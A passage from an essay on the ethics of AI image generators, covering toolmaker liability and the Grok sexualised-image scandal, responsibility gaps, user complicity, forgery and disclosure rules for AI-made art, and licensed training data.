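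People can also copy without knowing it. In 1976 an American judge ruled that George Harrison had subconsciously taken the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine", and that this infringed copyright even though he hadn't meant to copy. But Harrison had heard the earlier song, so he could have searched his memory for it. The café owner can't do that, but the developer can do something similar, because it chose the training data and can compare new pictures with it, as the researchers did when they looked for near-copies.

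### What toolmakers answer for

The company that sold a saw may be to blame for harm even when the carpenter who used it is not. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver after a wooden wheel on his car collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer and another company had made the wheel. Buick could have found the fault by inspecting the wheel. American law now generally recognises three kinds of product defect: a mistake in making a particular item, a design that makes every item unreasonably dangerous, and inadequate warnings.

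Makers also have to think about foreseeable misuse. General Motors once argued that it had no duty to design cars for collisions, because collisions are not part of a car's intended use. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1968 because collisions are foreseeable.

In 2010 a federal jury in Massachusetts awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring installer who had badly injured his hand on a table saw. His lawyers argued that the maker should have used a technology, already on sale in another company's saws, that stops the blade when it touches flesh. The jury also put part of the fault on Osorio. So the user and the maker can share the blame for one accident, even with the tool that defenders of AI generators like to mention.

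Makers aren't responsible for everything people do with their products. Knife makers aren't usually blamed for stabbings, because no one can make a knife that cuts meat but can't cut people. A maker's responsibility depends largely on whether it could have prevented the harm at a reasonable cost without making the product worse for its proper uses. For image generators, this varies with the harm. Developers can remove duplicate pictures from the training data, which should make near-copies of those pictures rarer. They can do much less about defamation, because a picture of a politician taking a bribe may be a lie in one setting and an obvious joke in another.

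### Grok

According to a timeline by Futurism, Musk announced on 24 December 2025 that people on his social network X could use Grok to edit images, including other people's photographs. Within days, users were asking it to undress women and girls in ordinary photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, based on separate estimates by the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The Center put the total at roughly 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites the Center's figure of at least 23,000 such images of children.

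On 3 January, X's safety team responded by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*. In its statement, the team boosted a reply in which Musk had said much the same to a user called DogeDesigner, who had argued that blaming Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad", since the person holding the pen decides what it writes. On 14 January, Musk added that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and would refuse to produce anything illegal, as Tom's Guide's *I’m not aware of it* (2026) reports.

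In July xAI sued a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors, accusing him of breaking its terms of service, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) explains that xAI wants him to cover the cost of his alleged victims' claims against the company. In its complaint xAI also says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

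xAI is right that these users were to blame. They chose the victim, wrote the instruction and got roughly what they asked for, so they had far more control and knowledge than the café owner. Their guilt doesn't clear the company, however, and the pen is a poor comparison for what the company did.

Unlike the maker of a pen, xAI could decide which requests Grok would carry out. Musk conceded this when he said that Grok would refuse illegal requests. The company had also foreseen the misuse, because its terms, which Techdirt quotes, expressly forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons". Without a working safeguard, such a rule is like a warning label on a saw that has no blade guard.

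Grok ran on xAI's computers and posted its pictures from its own account on X. That made xAI more like a print shop that prints and displays whatever customers request than like a pen maker, who is absent when somebody writes with the pen. Stability AI is closer to the pen maker, because it releases its models' weights for people to run on their own machines, where it can't refuse a request. But it can still choose what to train the models on and what to release. Michigan Public (2026) reports a class action against both companies over sexual images of children.

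There is also evidence of carelessness. The plaintiffs in an earlier suit allege that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, didn't use standard methods to filter sexual and abusive material out of its training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. No court has tested that allegation. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. While the trend was spreading, Musk had Grok put his own face on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect". That picture harmed nobody, but joking about the misuse of his own tool makes it harder to believe he was trying to prevent it.

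On Christmas Eve the company's staff might honestly have underestimated what people would do with the new feature, but by early January they could see the results on their own platform. Ashley St. Clair, who sued over sexualised images of herself, told Fortune (2026) that the damage was "completely foreseeable". Her lawyers argue that Grok is a defective product, "unreasonably dangerous as designed", and that what it publishes is xAI's own creation, The Verge reports.

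xAI sued her in return, saying that its terms require users to bring claims in Texas. She replies that the terms don't apply, because she isn't suing over her own use of the platform. Whatever the judges make of this, she has the better moral argument. A contract can settle which of two parties pays the other, but it can't reduce what either of them owes to the woman in the photograph.

### What regulators and courts have decided

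Regulators and courts have so far decided little, given the scale of the episode. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so it can investigate the network where the pictures appeared but not the company that built the generator. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no finding yet. If X broke the law, the fine could reach £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

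Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI directly in the High Court in London under data protection law and the rules against misuse of private information. She has asked for an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). Her lawyers argue that the way xAI built and trained Grok made the images possible. If she wins, the ruling would establish for sexualised images something like what the Munich court decided for song lyrics, that a developer can be held responsible for output that users asked for.

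The European Commission had still not resolved its investigation of X in early December, Vergnolle writes. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, and X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual reports. A European ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect that week.

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August makes companies that provide AI "nudify" apps liable to fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). In September, a federal judge refused xAI's request to suspend the law. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that another federal judge, in California, refused to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in deepfake images or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decides whether xAI is liable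 for the images. Legislators in Minnesota and Europe have rejected the idea that only the user is responsible for the output, but the courts hearing the victims' claims have not yet ruled on it.

### Too few people to blame, or too many?

The pictures made with Grok are a fairly easy case, because the users meant to do harm and the company could see them doing it. The café owner's lighthouse is harder, because nobody intended a copy. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap. He argued that we normally blame the maker of a machine for faults in its design and the operator for using it wrongly, because the maker can predict how it will behave and the operator can follow the instructions. But a learning machine follows rules that no programmer wrote. If neither maker nor operator can predict or control what it does, blaming either would be unfair. Society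 must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias's argument only partly fits the near-copy, because it requires the harm to be unpredictable. The café owner couldn't recognise the copy, and no engineer decided that the model should memorise that photograph or knew that it had. The engineers also couldn't say which pictures the model would reproduce. But by 2023 researchers had shown that models reproduce some of their training pictures, and that duplicates in the training data make this more likely. We blame a man who drives at night without headlights even though he doesn't know whom he will hit. The developer of a model released in 2021 might have had a real excuse, but a developer that ignores the problem in 2026 does not.

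Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, takes the opposite view from Matthias, that when AI does harm too many people are responsible. He is concerned with answerability, meaning that others can reasonably ask a person to explain and justify what she did. He gives a sufficient condition with two parts:

1. The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation, before it happened, to guard against harm of that type.

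Kiener argues that people can be answerable for harm that wasn't their fault. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology. Other philosophers hold that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement wasn't at fault. Kiener admits that his argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks his view best explains what we expect of the driver afterwards.

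He then considers harms with several causes. Suppose two assassins shoot the same man, and neither bullet would have killed him alone. Each only contributed to the death, but Kiener holds that each must answer for all of it, because nobody can divide the death into the parts each caused. Someone who contributed more may have a more pressing duty to answer, but even a small contributor has that duty.

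The near-copy has this structure, because the harm required both a model that had memorised the photograph and someone to prompt it. So the café owner contributed, as did the engineers, the people who compiled the training data, the testers and the executives who approved the release. Kiener assumes that everybody involved in developing or using AI must guard against the risks that normally come with it, so all of them owe the photographer an answer. The café owner can just say that she didn't know, that she is sorry and that she has taken the poster down. That seems to be what a decent person would say, but Matthias's account gives her no reason to say it.

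But Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma, because holding everyone to account is impractical and picking out a few would be arbitrary. For the near-copy, at least, singling out the developer doesn't seem arbitrary. Most of the people involved worked for that one company, which can answer for them all. It chose the data, could have removed the duplicates and may earn money from the pictures. Gong (2025) proposes a similar rule for cases where no one seems responsible. It gives responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and expected to benefit from it. The café owner arguably fits too, because she typed a prompt to save the cost of a photograph. But she gave up control over one poster, while the developer gave up control over what the model produces for all its users.

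Kiener's account is less satisfying about what comes after someone has explained the harm. He suggests that a fair system for demanding answers might leave little need for blame, except where an inquiry finds fault. The photographer would probably like an explanation, but she may also want a fee, and she could get the explanation without learning who should pay the fee. The law on defective products exists largely to settle who should pay.

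If the only difficulty is that many people contributed, the problem is much older than AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps reduce either to the problem of many hands, which also arises when a bridge collapses, or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. Bozenhard worries that responsibility for training data may be spread too widely, but on Kiener's account, sharing responsibility with many others excuses no one, including the developers who collected artists' work.

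### Does the user share the blame for training?

Even if the café owner's next poster copies nothing, an illustrator might object that she used a model whose developer trained it on artists' pictures without asking. She can share the blame for that training only if it wronged the artists, which is fairly clear for pirated copies and disputed for pictures on open display.

If it did, she still had no part in the original act by Kiener's condition, because the developer had finished training before she typed a word. But if she pays for a subscription, her money helps to fund the next model. The pamphleteer William Fox made a similar argument in 1791, when he urged British families to stop buying sugar from plantations worked by enslaved people. He reckoned that a family using five pounds of sugar a week would prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Nothing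 that developers have done to illustrators is remotely comparable to slavery, but in both cases people who don't commit a wrong can keep it going by paying for its products.

Fox's sum would be difficult to do for pictures. Sugar disappears when people eat it, so planters had to force people to grow more, whereas a developer can sell any number of pictures from a single round of training. Each purchase is therefore less closely tied to further taking. Somebody who downloads a free model and runs it at home may not support the developer at all. She benefits from what the developer did, which may be a reason to feel uneasy, but she isn't paying anyone to do it again.

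Blame also depends on what the user knows. A person who tried an image generator in the summer of 2022 had probably never heard of training data. Anyone who follows the news in December 2026 has heard the artists' complaint but usually can't find out what a particular product was trained on, because companies seldom disclose it. The company is more to blame than the user for that gap in her knowledge.

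Many users would reply that they make no difference, since OpenAI's customers make billions of images a week and no executive would notice if one of them left. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has answered a similar argument about buying factory-farmed chicken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trains another model on artists' work for every million subscribers it gains. One subscriber has only a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the decision, but if she does, she causes all of the resulting harm. On average, then, her subscription does a millionth of the harm, the same as if the million subscribers shared it equally.

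The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the company's decisions following sales closely. AI companies spend investors' money long before customers pay them, and they train new models mainly to keep up with competitors. One subscriber's chance of changing a decision may be much smaller than one in a million, so the calculation gives the café owner a very weak reason to cancel.

On another view, a person can be to blame without tipping the outcome. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Glover, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If every bandit takes one bean from every bowl, all the villagers go hungry, although no bandit has made a noticeable difference to any of them. The bandits are clearly still to blame. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whom Kiener quotes, writes that responsibility is not "cut up, like a pie" so that each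 person gets less as more people join in.

The bandit example is a good reply to a company that says no single picture matters to its model. It applies less well to users, because the bandits take the beans themselves, while subscribers pay a company that may have taken something. Ordinary users probably bear a little responsibility for helping to fund a practice they have reason to think unfair, but much less than the people who decide on it.

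Some users bear more of the blame. A games studio that replaces its illustrators with a generator is a large enough customer to ask what the developer trained it on, and perhaps to insist on an answer. Someone who puts Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt has chosen whose work to exploit. The hobbyist with thirty drawings is more than a customer, because he collected the drawings and trained on them himself, but his responsibility for the large model he started from is the same as the café owner's.

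## What credit does the user deserve, and what must they disclose?

The café owner may be responsible if her lighthouse poster copies a photograph, but she deserves little credit if customers admire it, because she only typed a sentence and had the result printed. She doesn't need to disclose this, since nobody assumes café owners paint their own posters. But an illustrator who sold the same picture as a watercolour would be lying to the buyer. Philosophers have mostly discussed this kind of lie in connection with forgery.

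### What is wrong with a forgery?

The best-known modern forger, Han van Meegeren, was a Dutch painter who thought critics had underrated him. *Artistic Crimes* (Dutton, 1979) recounts how he planned to humiliate them with a false Vermeer. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, and a leading authority on Dutch painting called it Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren found forgery so profitable that he kept quiet and painted more fakes. He confessed only after the Second World War, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the Nazis.

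Van Meegeren's canvas looked the same after his confession as before. In "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?" (1965), the philosopher Alfred Lessing concluded that it was therefore just as beautiful, but that it lacked originality in a sense that depends on the history of art. Vermeer worked out a new way of painting light and colour in the seventeenth century, and van Meegeren repeated it almost three hundred years later. Lessing thought this gap between the picture's style and its date made it a forgery.

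This implies, oddly, that a rival who signed Vermeer's name to his own paintings in Delft in 1665 would have left no gap, though he would plainly have been a forger. A painter today who had never heard of Vermeer but happened to paint like him would leave a large gap without deceiving anybody.

Dutton argues that a forgery misrepresents what its maker achieved. He imagines a listener, Smith, who loses his enthusiasm for a dazzling recording of Liszt's piano studies when a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. Dutton thinks this reaction is reasonable, because Smith had been admiring something he believed a person had done with ten fingers. Dutton also imagines a musician who promises an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed beforehand. The audience is mistaken about what he has done, even though he wrote every note himself.

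Suppose a man puts Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt and sells the resulting dragon as his own digital painting. On Lessing's account, the dragon is unoriginal because somebody else developed the style. It would be just as unoriginal if the man had painted it by hand or labelled it "AI-generated". If the style were new, there would be nothing wrong with the picture on Lessing's account. On Dutton's account, the man does wrong by claiming to have painted the picture, whether or not the style is new, and an honest label would put that right. Dutton's view therefore better explains what is wrong with presenting a generated picture as hand-made, and Lessing's helps explain why Rutkowski might still object to a labelled one.

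Dutton's example of the fake improvisation also applies to someone who trains a model on her own drawings and sells the model's pictures as new drawings. She hasn't taken anything from another artist, but she has still misled the buyer about how she made them.

What people need to disclose depends on what the audience expects. Dutton says that if speeding up tapes became normal, listeners would praise the engineers and nobody would be deceived. Digital painters don't have to announce that their software let them undo mistakes, because everybody knows it does. Audiences may one day expect the use of generators too, but they probably don't yet. UQ SchoolsNet's *Rethinking authorship in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an international survey about computer-written text, run in 2017–18 and repeated in 2024–25. Views of authorship had changed only a little, even though ChatGPT had appeared in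 between.

### Work that other people do

Artists have long taken credit for their assistants' work, as Renaissance masters did. Damien Hirst has said that he painted only a handful of his spot paintings himself, while his assistants made well over a thousand. He hasn't hidden this, so collectors know what they are buying. In 2012, posters for David Hockney's exhibition at the Royal Academy carried a note that he had made every work himself. The note made sense only because visitors could no longer assume this, and journalists took it as a dig at Hirst.

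People who make work for an artist sometimes want credit for it. The French sculptor Daniel Druet made wax figures for the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan, including a kneeling Hitler, and later claimed to be their author. In 2022 a Paris court rejected his claim, mainly because he had sued Cattelan's gallery and a museum instead of Cattelan. Users of an image generator face no such claim from it, so they can hide its contribution more easily than an artist can hide an assistant's.

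Ghostwriters agree to give up the credit. *AI Art is Theft* doesn't count them as victims of plagiarism, since they have also handed over responsibility for the contents. But the writer's agreement can't be all that matters, because a student who sells an essay to a classmate agrees just as freely as the ghostwriter of a footballer's memoirs. Handing in the bought essay is plagiarism because the teacher is relying on the classmate to have written it, whereas few readers suppose that the footballer wrote every sentence.

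Goetze therefore classes hidden delegation as deception, not theft. His art student did wrong by hiding where the picture came from. Disclosure would have removed that wrong, whereas admitting to a theft doesn't excuse it. The software also loses nothing when somebody else takes the credit. The people wronged are the teacher and the students who did their own painting or, in a competition, the organisers and the other entrants.

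### *The Electrician*

In 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen won the creative category of the Sony World Photography Awards' open competition with *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*. It looks like a 1940s portrait of two women, but he had made it with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. *The camera never lies?* (Seymour, 2023) reports that he walked on stage uninvited at the London ceremony in April and refused the prize. He said that he had entered as a "cheeky monkey" to find out whether competitions were prepared for AI images, and that they were not. He thinks photography and AI images are different and shouldn't compete. He calls AI images "promptography", and on his website, *Sony World Photography Awards 2023* separates them from his photographic work.

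Eldagsen and the organisers disagree about who misled whom. In Falmouth University's *Boris Eldagsen on AI generated images* (2023), he says that when they told him of his selection in mid-February, he immediately explained how he had made the picture and said they could disqualify him. In Hyperallergic's *German Photographer Refuses Award for His AI “Photo”*, he claims that neither Sony nor the organiser, Creo, would openly acknowledge that he had used AI until he forced the issue. The organisers told Seymour that he had confirmed a "co-creation" with AI before they announced the winners in March, and that the judges knew this when they gave him the prize. They said their creative category welcomed experimental methods, and accused Eldagsen of deliberately misleading them, which he had more or less admitted.

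Both accounts agree that the organisers knew about the AI before they announced the result. If Eldagsen entered without explaining his method, that deception had ended by then. He still hid his plan to refuse the prize, but that was a prank rather than a false claim to an achievement. If he is right that the organisers said nothing about the AI in public, they misled readers of the announcement, including the photographers who had lost. People who present a work to an audience can share the duty to say how it was made.

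Disclosure also fails if the audience doesn't understand it. Jason Allen named Midjourney when he entered the Colorado contest, but the judges later said they hadn't known it was an AI program. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray did the reverse of Eldagsen by entering a real photograph in the AI category of a competition. It showed a flamingo whose head was hidden as it scratched itself. The photograph won a prize, and the organisers then disqualified it. Astray had done more of the work himself than the judges supposed, but he had still misrepresented it.

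### What the rules require

Organisers have since adopted very different rules. In April 2025 the academy that awards the Oscars said that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, and that voters should consider how central a person was to the creative authorship. It didn't require film-makers to disclose their use of AI, so voters may have to guess how much of it a film used.

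The Indie Game Awards, by contrast, banned generative AI. In December 2025 they gave their main prize to *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, then withdrew it because the studio had used some AI-generated images during development. The images were a tiny part of the game and the studio had already replaced them, so players had hardly been misled about its achievement. But the studio had told the organisers that it used no generative AI, and the contest relied on such declarations.

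In the same month, an American association of science fiction writers said that authors who had used language models for part of their work could compete for its Nebula Awards if they disclosed the use. Members protested, and within days the association changed the rules. Authors must now disclose whether they used a language model at any point in the writing, and the association will disqualify their work if they did.

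San Diego Comic-Con's art show moved in the same direction. It used to accept AI images that were labelled and not for sale, and the label had to say if the prompt had asked for somebody's style. After artists objected in January 2026, the organisers banned AI images entirely. The old rule was unusual in giving some credit to the artist whose style the user had borrowed.

Publishers and shops tend to ask for disclosure rather than ban AI. Amazon requires authors who publish through its Kindle service to report AI-generated text and images, but not AI help with editing, and it doesn't show readers the answers. Valve shows players what developers disclose on Steam, its game shop. In January 2026, it clarified that developers must report AI content that players encounter, but not the use of tools that only save time.

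Universities have adopted similar practices. Vlaad's Canadian doctoral thesis, *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), includes a formal statement that Vlaad used no AI tools. Disclosure in exhibitions is less settled. Starostka, Vitasovic and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Attribution* that researchers have paid little attention to how exhibitions disclose the technical side of AI art.

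*Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues, 2023) proposes a standard for academic writing that would also work fairly well for pictures. Writers should acknowledge a program's help whenever they would acknowledge the same help from a person. They needn't mention that it suggested a title or shortened a sentence, but should mention a substantial contribution to the design of a paper. Porsdam Mann and colleagues disclosed that they had brainstormed with ChatGPT and submitted the exchange as an appendix. Under the same standard, an illustrator would need to disclose that a generator had painted the figures, but not that it had helped choose a frame.

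A label can also stop people from believing in events that never happened. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, though if the work is evidently artistic, they may do this in a way that doesn't spoil it. The requirement depends on what a picture shows, not on who deserves credit for it, so a photographer who faked a flood with an AI image generator would have to disclose it even if he had worked on the picture for a month.

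### Full blame and less credit

Porsdam Mann and colleagues wanted transparency partly because they think AI affects credit and blame differently. Carelessness can be enough to deserve blame for a bad result, but deserving credit for a good one requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who publishes a generated article without checking it is therefore to blame if it misleads readers, but can claim little credit if it is excellent. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect this to create "achievement gaps", in which people produce useful work that none of them can count as an achievement.

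This asymmetry applies to anyone who delegates work, and AI generators make delegating easy. A homeowner who hires a cheap electrician and ignores the smell of burning is partly to blame for the fire, but she gets no credit for the neat wiring in the kitchen. The asymmetry doesn't apply equally to every user, though. Allen's 624 prompts took real effort, so he deserves some credit for persistence even if he didn't determine the details of the picture. For generated texts, Vlaad suggests calling the user a curator, who discovers a text, instead of an author, who creates one. "Curator" would suit Allen quite well too.

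In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether the public sees credit and blame this way, using 1,802 participants in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin had written the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own writing. The post turned out to be either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. The table gives the average differences in points.

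| Country | Credit lost by using a standard model instead of none | Credit gained by using a personalised model instead of a standard one | Blame added by using a standard model instead of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 18.5 | 14.3 | 11.4 |
| United States | 24.7 | 17.6 | 5.5 (not significant) |
| China | 11.8 | 5.1 (not significant) | −3.1 (not significant) |
| Singapore | no data | 17.6 | no data |

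The researchers discarded the no-AI results from Singapore because a programming error had shown those participants information about language models.

Participants gave Robin more blame than credit in every version, including the ones without AI, but Earp and colleagues warn against comparing the two ratings directly because the scales differed. The change in each rating is better evidence. Using a standard model considerably reduced Robin's credit in all three countries with usable data, but it never significantly reduced the blame, and in Britain the blame rose.

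Robin only skimmed the post, so these results are weak evidence about users who spend days revising a picture. They also show whom people credit, and people can be wrong about who deserves credit.

With the personalised model, Robin received nearly as much credit as for writing without AI. Participants explained that the post drew on Robin's own earlier work. Khan, Mikalonytė and colleagues (2026) found something similar for pictures in *Personalizing AI art boosts credit, not beauty*. They showed 774 people in Britain identical paintings described as made by hand, with a standard generator, or with a generator personalised to the artist. Personalisation raised the credit participants gave the user and their willingness to call her the author.

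The people in these studies seem to have given extra credit for the user's earlier work, since a personalised model doesn't necessarily give its user more control over the next picture. That is reasonable up to a point, because the earlier drawings were an achievement. But the hobbyist trained his model on thirty drawings by an illustrator, so on this reasoning the extra credit should go to her.

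Many people would agree that the user deserves some credit. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, surveyed 432 people, some of whom generated pictures for an art competition that others judged. Participants were most likely to name the user and the artists whose work had trained the model as authors and owners. Those who had made pictures also rated their own more highly, especially when money was at stake, so users may not be the best judges of how much credit they deserve.

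### What a label does to a picture

People like a picture less when they think a machine made it. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes four experiments in which participants felt less awe at music or paintings labelled as AI-made. In the second, they also judged the painting labelled as AI-made less creative. In the third, AI had made both paintings, so the label alone must have caused the difference, which appeared only among participants with strongly human-centred beliefs about creativity. More recently, Khan and colleagues found that participants gave users more credit for using a personalised model, but didn't like the painting more or call it "true art" more readily. *Detecting Metadata Conditioned Response Drift* (2026), with 92 participants and 732 ratings, also found that ratings varied with whether people saw that AI was involved.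 A competition that told only some judges about AI use therefore couldn't fairly compare their scores.

But an AI label doesn't always lower a work's value. In 2018 Christie's advertised *Edmond de Belamy* as the first portrait by an algorithm to come up for auction. It had expected at most $10,000 and sold the portrait for $432,500. Novelty probably explains much of that price, and few buyers would pay extra for that novelty in 2026.

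Dutton gives a way to tell when a lower rating is reasonable. He borrows the philosopher John Dewey's example of an object that we admire as a primitive carving and then learn is a natural accident. Dutton says we can still call it graceful or jagged, but no longer witty, because wit has to come from somebody. In the same way, people who learn that a generator supplied most of a painting may reasonably find it less creative and feel less awe. It would be harder to justify finding the colours less pleasing, since they haven't changed.

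### Does disclosure punish honesty?

If a label makes people value a work less, a rule that requires one seems to penalise artists who tell the truth. Earp and colleagues suggest that losing credit could discourage people from admitting that they used AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers pay £100 for a hand-made picture and £60 for the same picture with an AI label. An artist who hides the AI gains £40. If being found out would cost her £200 in refunds and lost clients, she still profits on average unless the chance of discovery is above one in five. In the imitation experiment with prize-winning authors, detection software caught only 3 per cent of the passages that fine-tuned models wrote. At that rate, being caught would have to cost her more than £1,300 to make hiding the AI unprofitable.

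This shows that disclosure rules are hard to enforce, but not that they are unfair. The extra £40 was payment for work the artist hadn't done, so losing it isn't a punishment. Van Meegeren's canvases also lost value when he confessed, and few people think he should have kept selling them as Vermeers.

Other artists also lose money when users hide their use of AI. Suppose buyers would pay £100 for a hand-made picture and £60 for a generated one. If they know that a third of the pictures sold as hand-made are generated, but can't tell which, a sensible buyer will pay about £87 for any of them, since (100 + 100 + 60) ÷ 3 ≈ 87. Each artist who painted her picture by hand then loses £13 because other sellers lied.

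The objection is stronger against crude labels. If "AI" covers both someone who typed a sentence and someone who drew for a month and used a generator for the background, the label misrepresents what the second person achieved, which is also a fault by Dutton's standard. More detail seems to help. People penalise AI less when the artist explains how much she contributed, and they find news labelled "AI-generated" less credible than news labelled "AI-influenced". Disclosure may also be the safer choice for anyone likely to be caught. In experiments published in 2025, the management researchers Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less for admitting to using AI, and less still if somebody else exposed it.

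The Nebula rule comes closest to punishing honesty, because it disqualifies an author who admits to using a language model, while one who lies may win. Any ban that relies on entrants' own declarations has this problem, and a more detailed label can't fix it. The Louvre doesn't have to rely on its copyists' word, because it stamps their canvases. The nearest equivalent for illustrations is to ask for sketches, layered files or a recording of the artist at work, which some illustrators already post without being asked. Such checks make lying harder, but they also require people who have never used an image generator to keep proof of how they worked.

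## If every artist had agreed and been paid, what objections would remain?

An honest label tells buyers how an artist made a picture, but it doesn't help illustrators whose work a developer used without asking. A developer could meet their complaint by training only on pictures licensed from their owners for a fee. Any remaining objections would have to rest on something other than consent and payment.

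### Three cleaner models

Adobe released the image generator Firefly in 2023 as a "commercially safe" alternative to Midjourney. The company said it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of hundreds of millions of licensed images. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe's 'Ethical' AI Firefly Used Rivals' AI Images for Training* reported that Adobe had also used AI-generated images, some from Midjourney and other rivals, and had never made this clear when promoting Firefly's data as safer. Adobe said AI-generated images made up about 5 per cent of the training data, according to Shibu's *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney*. The company also paid bonuses to Adobe Stock contributors whose images it had used for training, including those who had submitted AI images.

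Five per cent of even 100 million pictures is 5 million. Midjourney's developer trained it on pictures scraped from the web, so Firefly indirectly drew on artists who had no agreement with Adobe. Adobe replied that it checks every submitted image for trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names, according to Tom's Guide's *Adobe Firefly used thousands of Midjourney images in training*. But Creative Bloq reproduced a post claiming that many of the AI images still had artists' names from the prompts in their metadata. Even if the check worked perfectly, it would miss a picture that imitated an illustrator's style without naming her.

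*Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) reports the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's view that the AI images probably didn't make Firefly less safe for commercial use, but undermined the idea that it was unique. "Commercially safe" is a promise to customers that nobody will sue them, which is different from a promise to artists. The name "Firefly" is also less informative than it was. *Firefly has evolved* (Moltenbrey, 2026) describes a change from a family of Adobe models into something broader, and the studio that Adobe (2026) announced in November also runs other companies' models. Someone who makes a picture "in Firefly" may be using a model that Adobe didn't train.

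Silk asks how critics would feel about a model trained only on work in the public domain. In the United States, this includes anything published before 1931, so a developer could use Dürer, Hokusai and many old photographs, whose makers can no longer lose commissions. The developer would also need captions, and if it generated them with a model trained on scraped pictures, the objection about consent would return in the same way it did at Adobe.

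Silk also imagines an artist who trains a model on her own work, as Anna Ridler did with her ink drawings. Such an artist has nobody else to ask or pay, unless she starts from a company's large model.

| Complaint | Licensed images | Public-domain work | The artist's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer didn't ask | Answered, if the licence clearly covered training | Nobody living to ask | Answered |
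| The developer didn't pay | Depends on the fee | Nobody living to pay | Answered |
| The model may reproduce a training picture | Remains | Remains, but costs no living artist a sale | Harmless to others |
| The model takes work from illustrators | Remains | Remains | Remains, on a small scale |
| Users may never learn to draw | Remains | Remains | Hardly applies, since she made the drawings |
| Pictures may look alike | Remains | Remains | Remains |

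### What artists say they want

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people, of whom seven were artists or designers, six were writers and seven were programmers. Twelve were employees and eight were freelancers. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and Fiverr, a website for freelance work, and asked them about consent, credit and compensation, the "three Cs" that campaigners often demand.

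All 20 wanted compensation if a company trained a model on their work, though many employees thought their salary was enough while they worked there. Almost all wanted to be asked first, except some employees who thought the company owned whatever it had paid them to make.

They disagreed more about credit. Some wanted recognition, but a freelance writer thought nobody would recognize her name. A product designer worried that a far-right group might generate images from his work, and he didn't want his name attached to pictures he couldn't control.

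Several people doubted that consent meant much in practice. One software engineer said that employees couldn't really stop their company from training on their code. Another was fairly comfortable with training while the tools were weak, but said he would be much more reluctant if they became good enough to threaten his job prospects. Models have improved a lot since then, so his answer may have changed. For some work, no fee would be enough. The product designer didn't much care what happened to the designs he made for his employer, but said he "would be mad" if someone profited from his personal projects.

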